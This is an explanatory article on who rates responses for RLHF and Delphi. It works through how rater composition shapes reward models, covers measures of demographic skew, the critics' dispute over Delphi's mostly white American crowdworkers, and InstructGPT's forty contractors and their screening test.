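# Who rates for RLHF: the demographics of preference-data raters compared with Delphi's crowdworkers

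## How raters' choices train a model, and what skew means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A developer pays people to compare two or more responses to the same request and choose the best, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of responses they chose. These people are raters, though papers also call them labellers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors. Their recorded choices are preference data, and the rater pool is everyone whose judgements go into one dataset. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, describe RLHF as a central framework for aligning large language models with human preferences. In practice, these are the preferences of the people in the rater pool. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set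 the pattern for later work, the pool was about forty people.

The same issue had come up a year earlier with Delphi, a model of moral judgement from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Delphi takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples "helping a friend", which Delphi judges good, and "helping a friend spread fake news", which it judges bad. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, consists of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements from five existing datasets, which *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) lists. Delphi learns directly to give the crowdworkers' verdicts, and it matches them on 92.8% of the examples that the researchers held back from training. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues,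 2025) describes those crowdworkers as primarily educated, white and American.

Raters influence a chat model less directly than crowdworkers influence Delphi. Developers first fit a statistical model to the raters' choices, then use it to optimise the chatbot, and either step can weaken or exaggerate the raters' views.

### From a choice to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Raters wrote examples of good responses, and supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts with such examples produced a starting model that could follow instructions. The team then sampled four to nine responses to each prompt and asked a rater to rank them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise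 choices, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 choices. About 33,000 prompts went through this stage.

The choices go into a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer puts out a single number, the reward $r$, for a given prompt and response. Raters never supply that number. They only pick one response over another, so the developer needs a formula that ties picks to rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

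$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. As Liu and colleagues point out, choices between pairs can therefore reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Take a single pair that many raters have compared, and let $p$ be the share who picked A. The loss for a gap $d$ is $-p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln(1-\sigma(d))$, where $\sigma(d)$ is the right-hand side of the formula above. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where the formula returns exactly $p$, which gives

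$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In this ideal case the reward gap is simply the pool's vote on a log-odds scale.

The last stage tunes the model against the reward. The model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of high-scoring responses. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. Without one, the model could drift into text that exploits the reward model's errors and that no rater would like. For a given prompt, the policy that best balances reward against penalty has a closed form, which Liu and colleagues derive:

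$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\tau$ is small, the reward outweighs the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, a later variant, adjusts the chat model on the preference data in one step, without a separate reward model. Its derivation uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same penalised objective, so the raters' choices influence the model in the same way. Other variants reduce the raters' influence by replacing human choices with another AI model's judgements or with automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

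### Two groups and one pair of responses

Suppose raters come from two groups. Members of group X prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and members of group Y prefer A 30% of the time. If X makes up a share $w$ of the pool, the share of choices that go to A is $0.8w + 0.3(1-w)$. The table shows the results for three pools at each stage of the pipeline, assuming the starting model gives only A or B, each half the time.

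| Pool | Choices for A | Reward gap, A minus B | Tuned model gives A, $\tau = 1$ | Same, $\tau = 0.2$ | Same, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% X, 10% Y | 75% | 1.10 (ln 3) | 75% | 99.6% | always |
| 50% X, 50% Y | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | always |
| 20% X, 80% Y | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 12% | never |

Although the groups hold the same views in every row, the reward model ranks A above B in two pools and B above A in the third. The ranking reverses where X makes up 40% of the pool.

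How much composition matters also depends on the penalty. At $\tau = 1$ the tuned model reproduces the vote, which is reasonable on a matter of taste. With a weaker penalty it exaggerates the vote, and with no penalty it always gives the winning response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this last case preference collapse, since the minority opinion is lost altogether. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with two groups of almost equal size, where an arbitrarily small shift in their shares flips the output from all of one response to all of the other. A large skew can also have no effect on a given answer if there is no penalty, as when the pool moves from 50% X to 90% X and A wins both votes.

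*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates preference collapse as a theorem and adds that it disproportionately affects groups that are scarce in the preference data. That seems right when the scarce group disagrees with the majority, but a small group that agrees with the majority loses nothing by being small.

The same principle holds with more than two responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. They treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income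 families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF on their feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but harms the poorer pupils a great deal.

The problem is partly skew and partly that a rater's choice doesn't show how much was at stake. Suppose 80% of users are high-income, and that when a response mentions the grant, each of them loses one unit of usefulness while each low-income user gains ten. Mentioning it then adds an average of 1.2 units per user ($0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1$), but four in five raters vote against it, even if the rater pool matches the users perfectly.

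Real preference data is messier than the table. The formula treats all raters' choices as samples of one shared preference, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can leave a model poorly aligned with the developer's intended population. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that standard practice treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, and notes that datasets do not reliably include rater IDs. Where the IDs are missing, nobody can work out which group cast which vote.

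Reward models also don't keep to the log-odds gaps. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 study of annotator disagreement, found that the reward gaps were similar in size for pairs on which raters agreed and pairs on which they split. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater, and one vote cannot show a 55–45 split, but the study found similar gaps even in reward models trained on every rater's label. If this is typical, the 0.20 in the middle row of the table is too low, and training turns narrow majorities into confident preferences more readily than the formula implies.

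### Measuring skew

Demographic skew is the difference between a pool's make-up and that of a reference population. There are two convenient ways to measure it.

The representation ratio looks at one group. It is the group's share of the pool divided by its share of the reference population, so 1 means parity, 2 means twice the expected presence and 0 means absence. Total variation distance covers all the groups at once:

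$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g |\text{pool share}_g - \text{reference share}_g|$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the pool that a developer would have to swap for members of other groups to get a match. The two measures can give different impressions of the same pool. If a group that makes up 1% of the population is missing from the pool, its representation ratio is 0, the worst possible, but its absence adds only about 0.01 to the total distance. The distance also depends on how fine the categories are. Merging "Kenyan" and "Filipino" into "non-American" can lower the distance but never raise it, so distances are comparable only between pools that use the same categories.

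Both measures are meaningful only relative to a stated reference population. For the pool that is 90% X, suppose that X makes up 60% of US adults, 15% of adults worldwide and 95% of the model's users (these three figures are invented).

| Reference population | X's share of it | Ratio for X | Ratio for Y | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Adults worldwide | 15% | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
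| The model's users | 95% | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

This pool is badly skewed compared with the world's population, but it comes close to matching the model's users and, if anything, has too many members of Y. Whether the raters are representative therefore depends on the population they are compared with.

Statistics can't settle which population's preferences should count, because that is a question of legitimacy. Ouyang and colleagues list several candidates besides their raters, including the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products, and the wider public it may affect. They claim only to have aligned InstructGPT to a specific group for a specific purpose, and they think it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once. An American company with mostly American customers might reasonably choose US adults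 or its own users as the benchmark, but for a chatbot used worldwide, the world's population seems harder to dismiss.

### Composition, disagreement and transmission

People arguing about raters tend to conflate three questions. The first is composition, or whether the pool resembles the population in question. The second is disagreement, or whether people in the pool judge responses differently from people outside it. The third is transmission, or whether that difference reaches the finished model.

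With two groups, the pool's vote differs from the reference population's by the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the groups' preferences. With more groups, this product is an upper limit. In the two-group example, the difference from adults worldwide is $0.75 \times 0.5$, or 37.5 percentage points. The pool chooses A 75% of the time, while adults worldwide would choose it 37.5% of the time, so the ranking reverses. The difference from US adults is $0.30 \times 0.5$, or 15 points, and A wins either way. If both groups preferred A 60% of the time, the difference would be zero however skewed the pool was.

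How much demographic groups disagree will depend on the request. Every item in the Commonsense Norm Bank is a moral or social judgement, which a rater's background is likely to affect. InstructGPT's prompts were mostly requests to generate text, answer questions, brainstorm, chat or rewrite, and it is hard to see why two groups should differ much over which of two summaries is more accurate. Raters may also be untypical of their own demographic group, because they have sought out paid rating work and perhaps passed a screening test. A pool could therefore match a population on age, sex and nationality and still vote differently from it.

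Transmission is the least certain of the three. Raters work from written instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they also aligned the model to their own preferences by writing those instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room. They add that the model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model, the tuning data and the method. A tuned model may therefore express a view that came from internet text and that no rater endorsed, so a resemblance between a model's opinions and those common in its raters' demographic groups is weak evidence that the raters caused it.

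González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue from the philosophy of science that raters' backgrounds may significantly influence a model, and that too narrow a group risks outputs that are both ethically and factually limited. They also suggest that many raters with distinct standpoints can provide balance even if each rater is not balanced. Their argument is a good reason to expect an effect, but they do not measure its size. A textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still lists as open questions who completes the data, how a lack of diversity shows up in the model, and how many people it takes to represent a population.

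Finding that a pool is skewed answers the question of composition, but not those of disagreement or transmission. To establish disagreement, a researcher needs ratings of the same responses from people inside and outside the over-represented group. Testing transmission is more expensive because it requires at least two models that differ only in whose ratings were used to tune them.

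## Delphi's crowdworkers and the critics' charge

The Delphi preprint has two versions, and the later one includes much more about the raters. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented the model in *Delphi* in October 2021, alongside a public demo, and critics responded before the end of the year. The 2022 revision, retitled *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, gives the number of examples from each source, adds a table of crowdworkers' demographics and replies to the critics. Jiang and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

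### Five datasets and their labels

The team built the Commonsense Norm Bank entirely from labels that crowdworkers had already given in five datasets, which it recast in a common format. The shares in the table are calculated from the counts in the revised paper.

| Dataset | Examples | Share of the Norm Bank | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | 86.7% | A worker's judgement of an everyday action |
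| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 8.6% | Whether a worker wrote the action as moral or immoral |
| SCRUPLES | 28,296 | 1.7% | Workers' choice of the less ethical of two actions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 1.7% | Workers' ratings of online posts as offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 1.3% | A right-or-wrong verdict on a short scenario |

Social Chemistry is the largest source of Delphi's training data. Its one-sentence situations come from the Reddit forums "Am I the Asshole?" and "Confessions", a corpus of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about each situation. Each rule combines a judgement ("it's rude") with an action ("running the blender at 5am"). The dataset also classes each action as good, bad or discretionary, and Delphi learned to predict both that class and the wording of the judgement.

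The Delphi team then made several training examples from the same rule. An action could appear in four versions, with or without its situation and as a statement or a question. The whole rule could also appear as a claim for Delphi to accept and, after a largely automatic rewrite, as a claim for it to reject. One worker's rule can therefore yield six examples, so the 1.7 million examples represent far fewer separate judgements. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules, and 137 people worked on it, an average of more than 2,000 rules per person.

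The same 137 people also influenced Moral Stories, because its workers wrote short stories illustrating norms that those people had written for Social Chemistry. Each story included one action that followed the norm, which Delphi labels "good", and one that broke it, which Delphi labels "bad". Counting both datasets, the Social Chemistry workers influenced about 95% of the Norm Bank.

SCRUPLES is the closest of the five to RLHF preference data, because its workers compared two actions and picked one. The Delphi team reversed the labels so that the model would learn to pick the more acceptable action. ETHICS leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so its labels contain little moral disagreement. The team included Social Bias Frames to counter prejudice. They turned each post into the act of posting it, and labeled the act bad if the post was offensive or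 lewd. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the workers supplied only the class, and phrases such as "it's bad" come from a hand-written list.

### Who the crowdworkers were

The revised paper reproduces what the creators of the five datasets had reported about their workers. Three of the five had reported something.

| | Social Chemistry | Social Bias Frames | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89% | 82% | 76.9% |
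| Black | 7% | 4% | 6.2% |
| Asian | not given | 4% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic | not given | 4% | 1.5% |
| Women | 55% | 55% | 49.2% |
| Age | 39% aged 30–39 | 36 ± 10 years | 35.4% aged 30–39 |
| Bachelor's degree | 44% | not given | 42.3% |
| Link to the US | 94% had spent ten or more years there | not given | 98.5% located there |

These groups are small. The Moral Stories percentages are consistent with a pool of 130 people, in which case the 1.5% who are Hispanic would be two workers.

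The table has no demographic information for ETHICS or SCRUPLES. Together they supplied 49,244 examples, or 2.9% of the Norm Bank. They make up 2.7% of the examples used for training rather than validation or testing.

The missing demographics for ETHICS and SCRUPLES can hardly change the overall picture. The documented pools average 88% white when weighted by the number of examples each supplied. The figure for the whole Norm Bank would fall to 85% if nobody who worked on ETHICS or SCRUPLES was white, and would stay at 88% if everybody was. This calculation assumes that workers within a pool contributed equally, which may well be wrong. So few people produced most of the data that a handful of prolific workers could shift the true figure by several points.

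The evidence that the workers were American is slightly weaker than the evidence that they were white. Workers who had lived in the US for ten years were not necessarily citizens, and Social Bias Frames does not report its workers' country. Still, the two pools that supplied 95% of the data consisted almost entirely of people who lived in the US or had long experience of it.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* reports that the undocumented workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Large studies have found that its US workers tend to be younger, more educated and more likely to be white than the US population, and to have lower incomes. The three documented pools are consistent with that profile. The ETHICS and SCRUPLES workers were probably similar, but nobody has the records to confirm it.

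### What the critics objected to

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) focused on Delphi's claim to diversity. By their count, the first version of the Delphi paper uses the word "diverse" 16 times. They considered three possible meanings: diverse moral views in the data, annotators from diverse backgrounds, and examples that vary in topic, vocabulary and length.

The critics concluded that the pool of crowdworkers was decidedly skewed towards white North Americans. They cited the papers behind Social Bias Frames and Moral Stories, two datasets that account for only a tenth of the Norm Bank. A table that Jiang and colleagues later published strengthens the critics' case, because it shows that an even larger share of the Social Chemistry workers, who supplied most of the rest, were white.

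Talat and colleagues conceded that demographic attributes are "at best, an imperfect proxy" for moral views. They argued that showing the workers' morals were diverse therefore required asking the workers about them, and they found no sign that the Delphi team had done so. This is a fair objection to the claim of diversity, but it also limits the demographic charge. Workers in a mostly white pool could still disagree widely about morals, and matching the census would not guarantee such disagreement.

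The critics were more willing to accept that the examples were varied, since the five datasets came from projects with different purposes. But they found no analysis of vocabulary or length supporting this, and they argued that merging several datasets does not by itself make the examples varied. They also noted that all five drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population.

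The Reddit point needs some qualification because Delphi used only the short ETHICS scenarios, which crowdworkers wrote, and left out the long ones from Reddit. Reddit users described quarrels and confessions, but crowdworkers decided what was rude or wrong. A young, male forum will affect which situations are in Delphi's data, perhaps with more about flatmates and girlfriends and less about caring for grandchildren, but the verdicts came from pools in which around half the workers were women.

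Talat and colleagues had a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if Delphi's raters were perfectly representative. They argue that people form and revise their ethics through debate, so an average of existing judgements cannot replace that process. They also reject the team's description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people in fact believe. In their view, a system that returns a verdict on any act is prescribing, and conflicting judgements give no coherent basis for a prescription. Even if they are wrong, the skew of the rater pool is still a problem.

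### Training labels and output checks

In one part of their critique, Talat and colleagues confuse two groups of workers. They explain how the Norm Bank was crowdsourced by describing Mechanical Turk workers who did not label it. These workers judged whether Delphi's own answers were plausible, with three workers per answer and a majority vote. Talat and colleagues correctly complain that the Delphi team gave no demographic information about them.

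To evaluate the finished model, Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, showed Delphi's written judgement on each to three crowdworkers and took the majority opinion. These evaluators accepted 91.2% of its judgements on free-form descriptions of acts and 94.3% of its answers to yes-or-no moral claims. Their votes weren't used to train Delphi, so their missing demographics affect what its accuracy scores mean but not where its views came from. The evaluators probably resembled the people who wrote the labels, since both groups came from the same marketplace. If they did, a high score shows that Delphi satisfies people like its own raters. Evaluators from elsewhere might have accepted fewer answers.

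The workers whose demographics were not documented matter more for Delphi+, an updated model that Jiang and colleagues trained after the demo went public. They selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the demo, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other social identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. When corrections differed, the team kept them rather than settling the difference by vote. The team then trained Delphi+ on the resulting set of about 200,000 query-answer pairs together with the Norm Bank.

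These annotators did supply training labels, but the demographic table omits them because it lists only the five original datasets. If all 200,000 pairs went into training, the share of training data with no documented raters rises from 2.7% to about 15%. Many of the new labels also concern race, religion and nationality, where a rater's background seems especially likely to matter.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi and Delphi+, the version trained with the extra labels, on statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.30% of cases and Delphi+ in 0.68%. Delphi failed most often for socio-economic groups such as the homeless (6.07%), much less often for racial and ethnic groups (0.63%), and never for gender groups. This is good evidence that a modest amount of new data can shift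 a model's judgements, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who the raters were, because the new annotators also answered different questions.

### The authors' reply

The first version of the Delphi paper had already stated that its judgements centred on the English-speaking cultures of the United States, and Talat and colleagues quote the passage. They disputed the sentence just before it, on moral relativity, in which Jiang and colleagues wrote that they had drawn on diverse judgements "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". That phrase can easily mislead, because accepting workers regardless of background means only that nobody selected them by background. A pool recruited that way will resemble the marketplace it came from.

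The demographic table appears to have been added in 2022. In 2021, Talat and colleagues took their figures from the papers behind the source datasets and objected that the Delphi team had offered no evidence of its annotators' ages, genders or backgrounds. The version they read probably did not include the table.

The revision also acknowledges more openly that human-written datasets may carry crowdworkers' ideologies, and that Delphi therefore mainly reflects American social expectations. Delphi's answers suggest some knowledge of other cultures. It calls kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also calls the greeting "okay" in Qatar, which the team marks as a mistake, and it calls eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues list moving beyond the North American value system among their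 open problems. Their demographic table also supports the critics' claim about the skew, so the two sides no longer seem to disagree about the pool's composition.

Jiang and colleagues disagree with Delphi's critics about how much the crowdworkers' demographics matter. They reply that no dataset can represent every viewpoint, so any system trained on many people's labels will exclude some. That is true, but it does not explain why these particular viewpoints are missing. A team could recruit more Black or Indian workers without representing everyone.

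Delphi's developers also compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports the moral opinions of many countries without endorsing them. The comparison answers the charge that Delphi must be prescriptive. It is a weaker defence of the data, because the survey breaks its results down by country or region, so readers can see whose opinion each number represents, while Delphi gives one answer without saying whose opinion it represents. The developers note that the method could produce separate models for particular countries or languages if someone collected the judgements.

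They also cite research in experimental philosophy which found that ordinary people's philosophical intuitions vary surprisingly little between demographic groups. This argument could do more to weaken the charge, because if everyday moral judgements are equally stable, a skewed pool would give nearly the same labels as a balanced one. But they state in the first version of their paper that people of different ages, genders, cultures and politics judge by different moral standards. Both claims could be true, but of different questions. Stealing from a friend may get the same verdict nearly everywhere, while living with a partner before marriage may not. The Norm Bank can't show which kind of question is more common, because it has almost no raters from outside the US. A later study partly addressed this by comparing Delphi with raters from 87 countries.

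Jiang and colleagues suggest that averaging many judgements may bring a model closer to moral truth, if there is such a thing, much as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging works only when the guessers' errors differ and so cancel out, and they warn elsewhere in the revised paper that crowdsourced morality is susceptible to prejudices that crowdworkers share.

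### Delphi's moral and political leanings

A skewed pool becomes a practical problem when its views show up in the model. On free-form examples, with the classes reduced to acceptable and unacceptable, Delphi matched 93.5% of the crowdworkers' labels. GPT-3 without any examples matched 52.3%, less than the 66.1% from always choosing the most common label. So on questions like those in the Norm Bank, Delphi's verdicts come largely from its raters and not just from the internet text used to train the underlying model.

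*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* tested whether the resemblance extends to general principles, using adapted versions of standard psychological questionnaires. The paper predicted that Delphi would share the outlook of young, English-speaking North Americans. On a questionnaire measuring the weight people give to personal autonomy, community and divinity, Delphi's answers put autonomy first, as younger Americans tend to. On another, its answers ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty to one's group lowest. Americans who call themselves liberal also tend to put care and fairness first, while conservatives usually give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

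*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* concludes that Delphi tends to mirror the groups its annotators came from. The results fit that conclusion, but the researchers had to adapt the test considerably. In part of the second questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every original statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so its raw answers did not distinguish one principle from another. The researchers instead measured how consistently it rejected milder statements, such as sometimes being ashamed of one's country's history. The resulting ranking may partly reflect how Delphi handles words like "sometimes".

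Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared Delphi with American political opinion. He took social issues from ISideWith, a website that recommends parties based on users' answers to policy questions, and turned each question into a statement that Delphi could judge. Because small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer, he had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each statement in several ways. He then tested whether Delphi was less certain about divisive issues, and whether its answers were closer to those of some parties' supporters than to those of the public as a whole.

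For the test of certainty, Rystrøm measured how divided the public was. When a share $p$ of respondents says yes, his measure is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a 90–10 split. He measured Delphi's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities it gave to yes, no and neutral, which is highest when all three are equally likely. He found no relation between the two ($p = 0.37$ on the significance test). Delphi was confident about most issues whether or not Americans agreed on them, so someone who asked it about a contested question would not learn that the public was split. Talat and colleagues had thought that a well-fitted model might at least reproduce the spread of opinion among its raters. Rystrøm's result gives little reason to expect this, though it does not test it directly, since the raters may have been less divided than the public.

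To compare Delphi with the parties, he scored alignment as 1 minus the gap between Delphi's share of yes answers and that of a party's supporters. If 80% of the supporters say yes and Delphi gives 60%, alignment is 0.8. Alignment with eight of the 12 parties differed significantly from the overall average. Democrats scored 0.11 above it and Republicans 0.14 below, so Delphi was typically about 25 percentage points closer to Democrats than to Republicans. That gap is large, but party accounted for only 11% of the variation in alignment, and much of the rest depended on the issue.

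The audit has two weaknesses that could affect the size of this gap. Visitors to ISideWith choose to take part and, as Rystrøm acknowledges, are probably younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. He also phrased every statement affirmatively. If Delphi tends to agree with affirmative statements, as its questionnaire answers may suggest, it will look closer to whichever party answers yes to more of the questions.

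Even if the Democratic lean is real, the raters' recorded demographics do not explain it well. White Americans vote Republican more often than other Americans do, so race alone would predict a lean the other way. The raters' politics, which were not reported for any of the three pools, are a likelier explanation. Democrats and liberals are overrepresented among Mechanical Turk workers, according to research that *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* cites, and many of Delphi's raters were probably Democrats or liberals. But without a second model trained on other people's labels, Rystrøm could not rule out that the lean came from the underlying model.

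## OpenAI's forty contractors for InstructGPT

OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in 2022, a few months after the dispute over Delphi began. It had hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. The paper includes a table of results from a demographic survey of the contractors. Filipinos and Bangladeshis are the two largest nationalities in it, so the pool looks very different from Delphi's. But only 19 people answered the survey, and some later papers have misreported the results.

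These figures are now a historical record, and nobody should assume that OpenAI's current raters resemble the people it hired for InstructGPT.

The contractors had a lot of influence for such a small group, because they wrote and ranked responses for training and also judged the finished model. If they split the reward-model prompts equally, each contractor ranked responses to about 830 of them. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the task full-time. They thank the labellers by name in the paper's acknowledgements, which list 39 different names.

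### The screening test

Earlier RLHF projects at OpenAI had mostly dealt with summaries. InstructGPT's prompts covered much more, including some sensitive subjects, so the company wanted raters who would notice harmful content and understand the preferences of different demographic groups. It assessed candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political content. The researchers flagged the same texts and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
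2. Candidates ranked several responses to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each response from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for both flagging and ranking, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. Because the last question has no right answer, the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

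OpenAI used that question as a substitute for hiring contractors by demographic criteria, which Ouyang and colleagues say it could not do for legal reasons. It tried to assemble a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many groups, but such a team need not include members of those groups. A candidate may be good at spotting insults against Muslims without being Muslim or sharing any view common among Muslims.

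Even under the legal constraint, a developer can influence its raters' demographics by choosing among vendors, which recruit in different countries. OpenAI's choice of vendors and the vendors' choice of countries probably explain the number of Filipinos and Bangladeshis better than the screening test does.

### How a test of agreement narrows opinion

The flagging and ranking tests scored candidates against the researchers' judgements. This works well for catching careless candidates, such as one who ranks a garbled response above a clear one. But careful people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive, so a low score could reflect either different values or mistakes.

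Suppose a test has 100 items, 30 of them contested (all figures here are invented). On the other 70, every candidate agrees with the researchers 85% of the time. On the contested items, candidates who share the researchers' outlook agree with them 80% of the time, and candidates with a different outlook agree 40% of the time. The average scores are 83.5% and 71.5%. With a firm cutoff at 75%, and allowing for chance variation in scores, about 99% of the like-minded candidates pass but only 23% of the others. If the candidates were evenly split at the start, the like-minded ones make up 81% of the resulting pool.

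Both groups did equally well on the uncontested items, so the test has narrowed the range of opinion in the pool without making raters more careful on those items. If the two outlooks are equally common in every nationality, the mix of nationalities also stays the same, so a demographic survey would not show the change.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's test had a weaker effect than this. The company also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. If the test had selected strongly for a shared outlook, the screened raters should have agreed more often. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups may have rated different material.

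It is also unclear how much the test improved the quality of the labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes OpenAI's earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, reports that the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. If the InstructGPT researchers were similar, some of them might have struggled to reach their own 75% cutoff. The summarisation team also found that leaving out the labels of workers with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model. This suggests that a developer could tolerate more disagreement than OpenAI's cutoff implies, although the team had already dismissed the lowest performers, so screening may still be useful.

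### The nineteen answers

OpenAI's survey was voluntary and anonymous. The table lists every figure Ouyang and colleagues report, with the number of people each percentage implies.

| Question | Answer | Reported share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 50.0% | 9 |
| | Female | 44.4% | 8 |
| | Nonbinary or other | 5.6% | 1 |
| Ethnicity | White / Caucasian | 31.6% | 6 |
| | Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 10 |
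| | Indigenous / Native American / Alaskan Native | 0.0% | 0 |
| | East Asian | 5.3% | 1 |
| | Middle Eastern | 0.0% | 0 |
| | Latinx | 15.8% | 3 |
| | Black / of African descent | 10.5% | 2 |
| Nationality | Filipino | 22% | 4 |
| | Bangladeshi | 22% | 4 |
| | American | 17% | 3 |
| | Albanian | 5% | 1 |
| | Brazilian | 5% | 1 |
| | Canadian | 5% | 1 |
| | Colombian | 5% | 1 |
| | Indian | 5% | 1 |
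| | Uruguayan | 5% | 1 |
| | Zimbabwean | 5% | 1 |
| Age | 18–24 | 26.3% | 5 |
| | 25–34 | 47.4% | 9 |
| | 35–44 | 10.5% | 2 |
| | 45–54 | 10.5% | 2 |
| | 55–64 | 5.3% | 1 |
| | 65 or over | 0% | 0 |
| Highest education | Less than high school | 0% | 0 |
| | High school | 10.5% | 2 |
| | Undergraduate degree | 52.6% | 10 |
| | Master's degree | 36.8% | 7 |
| | Doctorate | 0% | 0 |

The nationality percentages fit 18 answers, not 19. Four people out of 18 is 22% and three is 17%, whereas out of 19 they would be 21% and 16%. One person out of 18 is 5.6%, which the paper seems to have rounded down to 5%. The gender percentages also fit 18 answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which compares the 1,500 people who gave feedback for it with earlier rater pools, recalculates gender over all 19 respondents and puts the remaining person under "prefer not to say" or "other".

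The ethnicity answers add up to 22, so some people must have chosen more than one. Ten people chose "Southeast Asian", but only four were Filipino, and no other Southeast Asian nationality appears in the table. The table has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis and the Indian probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the nearest option. Ouyang and colleagues say that their raters mostly come from the US or Southeast Asia, which is true of the respondents only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. Americans and Filipinos alone make up seven of the 18.

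### What the other raters could change

About 21 raters did not answer the survey, and one respondent seems to have skipped the nationality question. That leaves 22 people of unknown nationality. If $k$ of the $m$ people who answered a question belong to a group, and the pool has $N$ members, the group's true share lies between these limits:

$$\frac{k}{N} \le \text{share} \le \frac{k + (N - m)}{N}$$

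For Filipinos, $k = 4$, $m = 18$ and $N = 40$. If none of the other 22 raters was Filipino, the share is 4 out of 40, or 10%. If all 22 were, it is 26 out of 40, or 65%.

| Group | Among those who answered | Lowest possible share of the 40 | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 4 of 18 | 10% | 65% |
| Bangladeshi | 4 of 18 | 10% | 65% |
| American | 3 of 18 | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| White | 6 of 19 | 15% | 67.5% |
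| Women | 8 of 18 | 20% | 75% |
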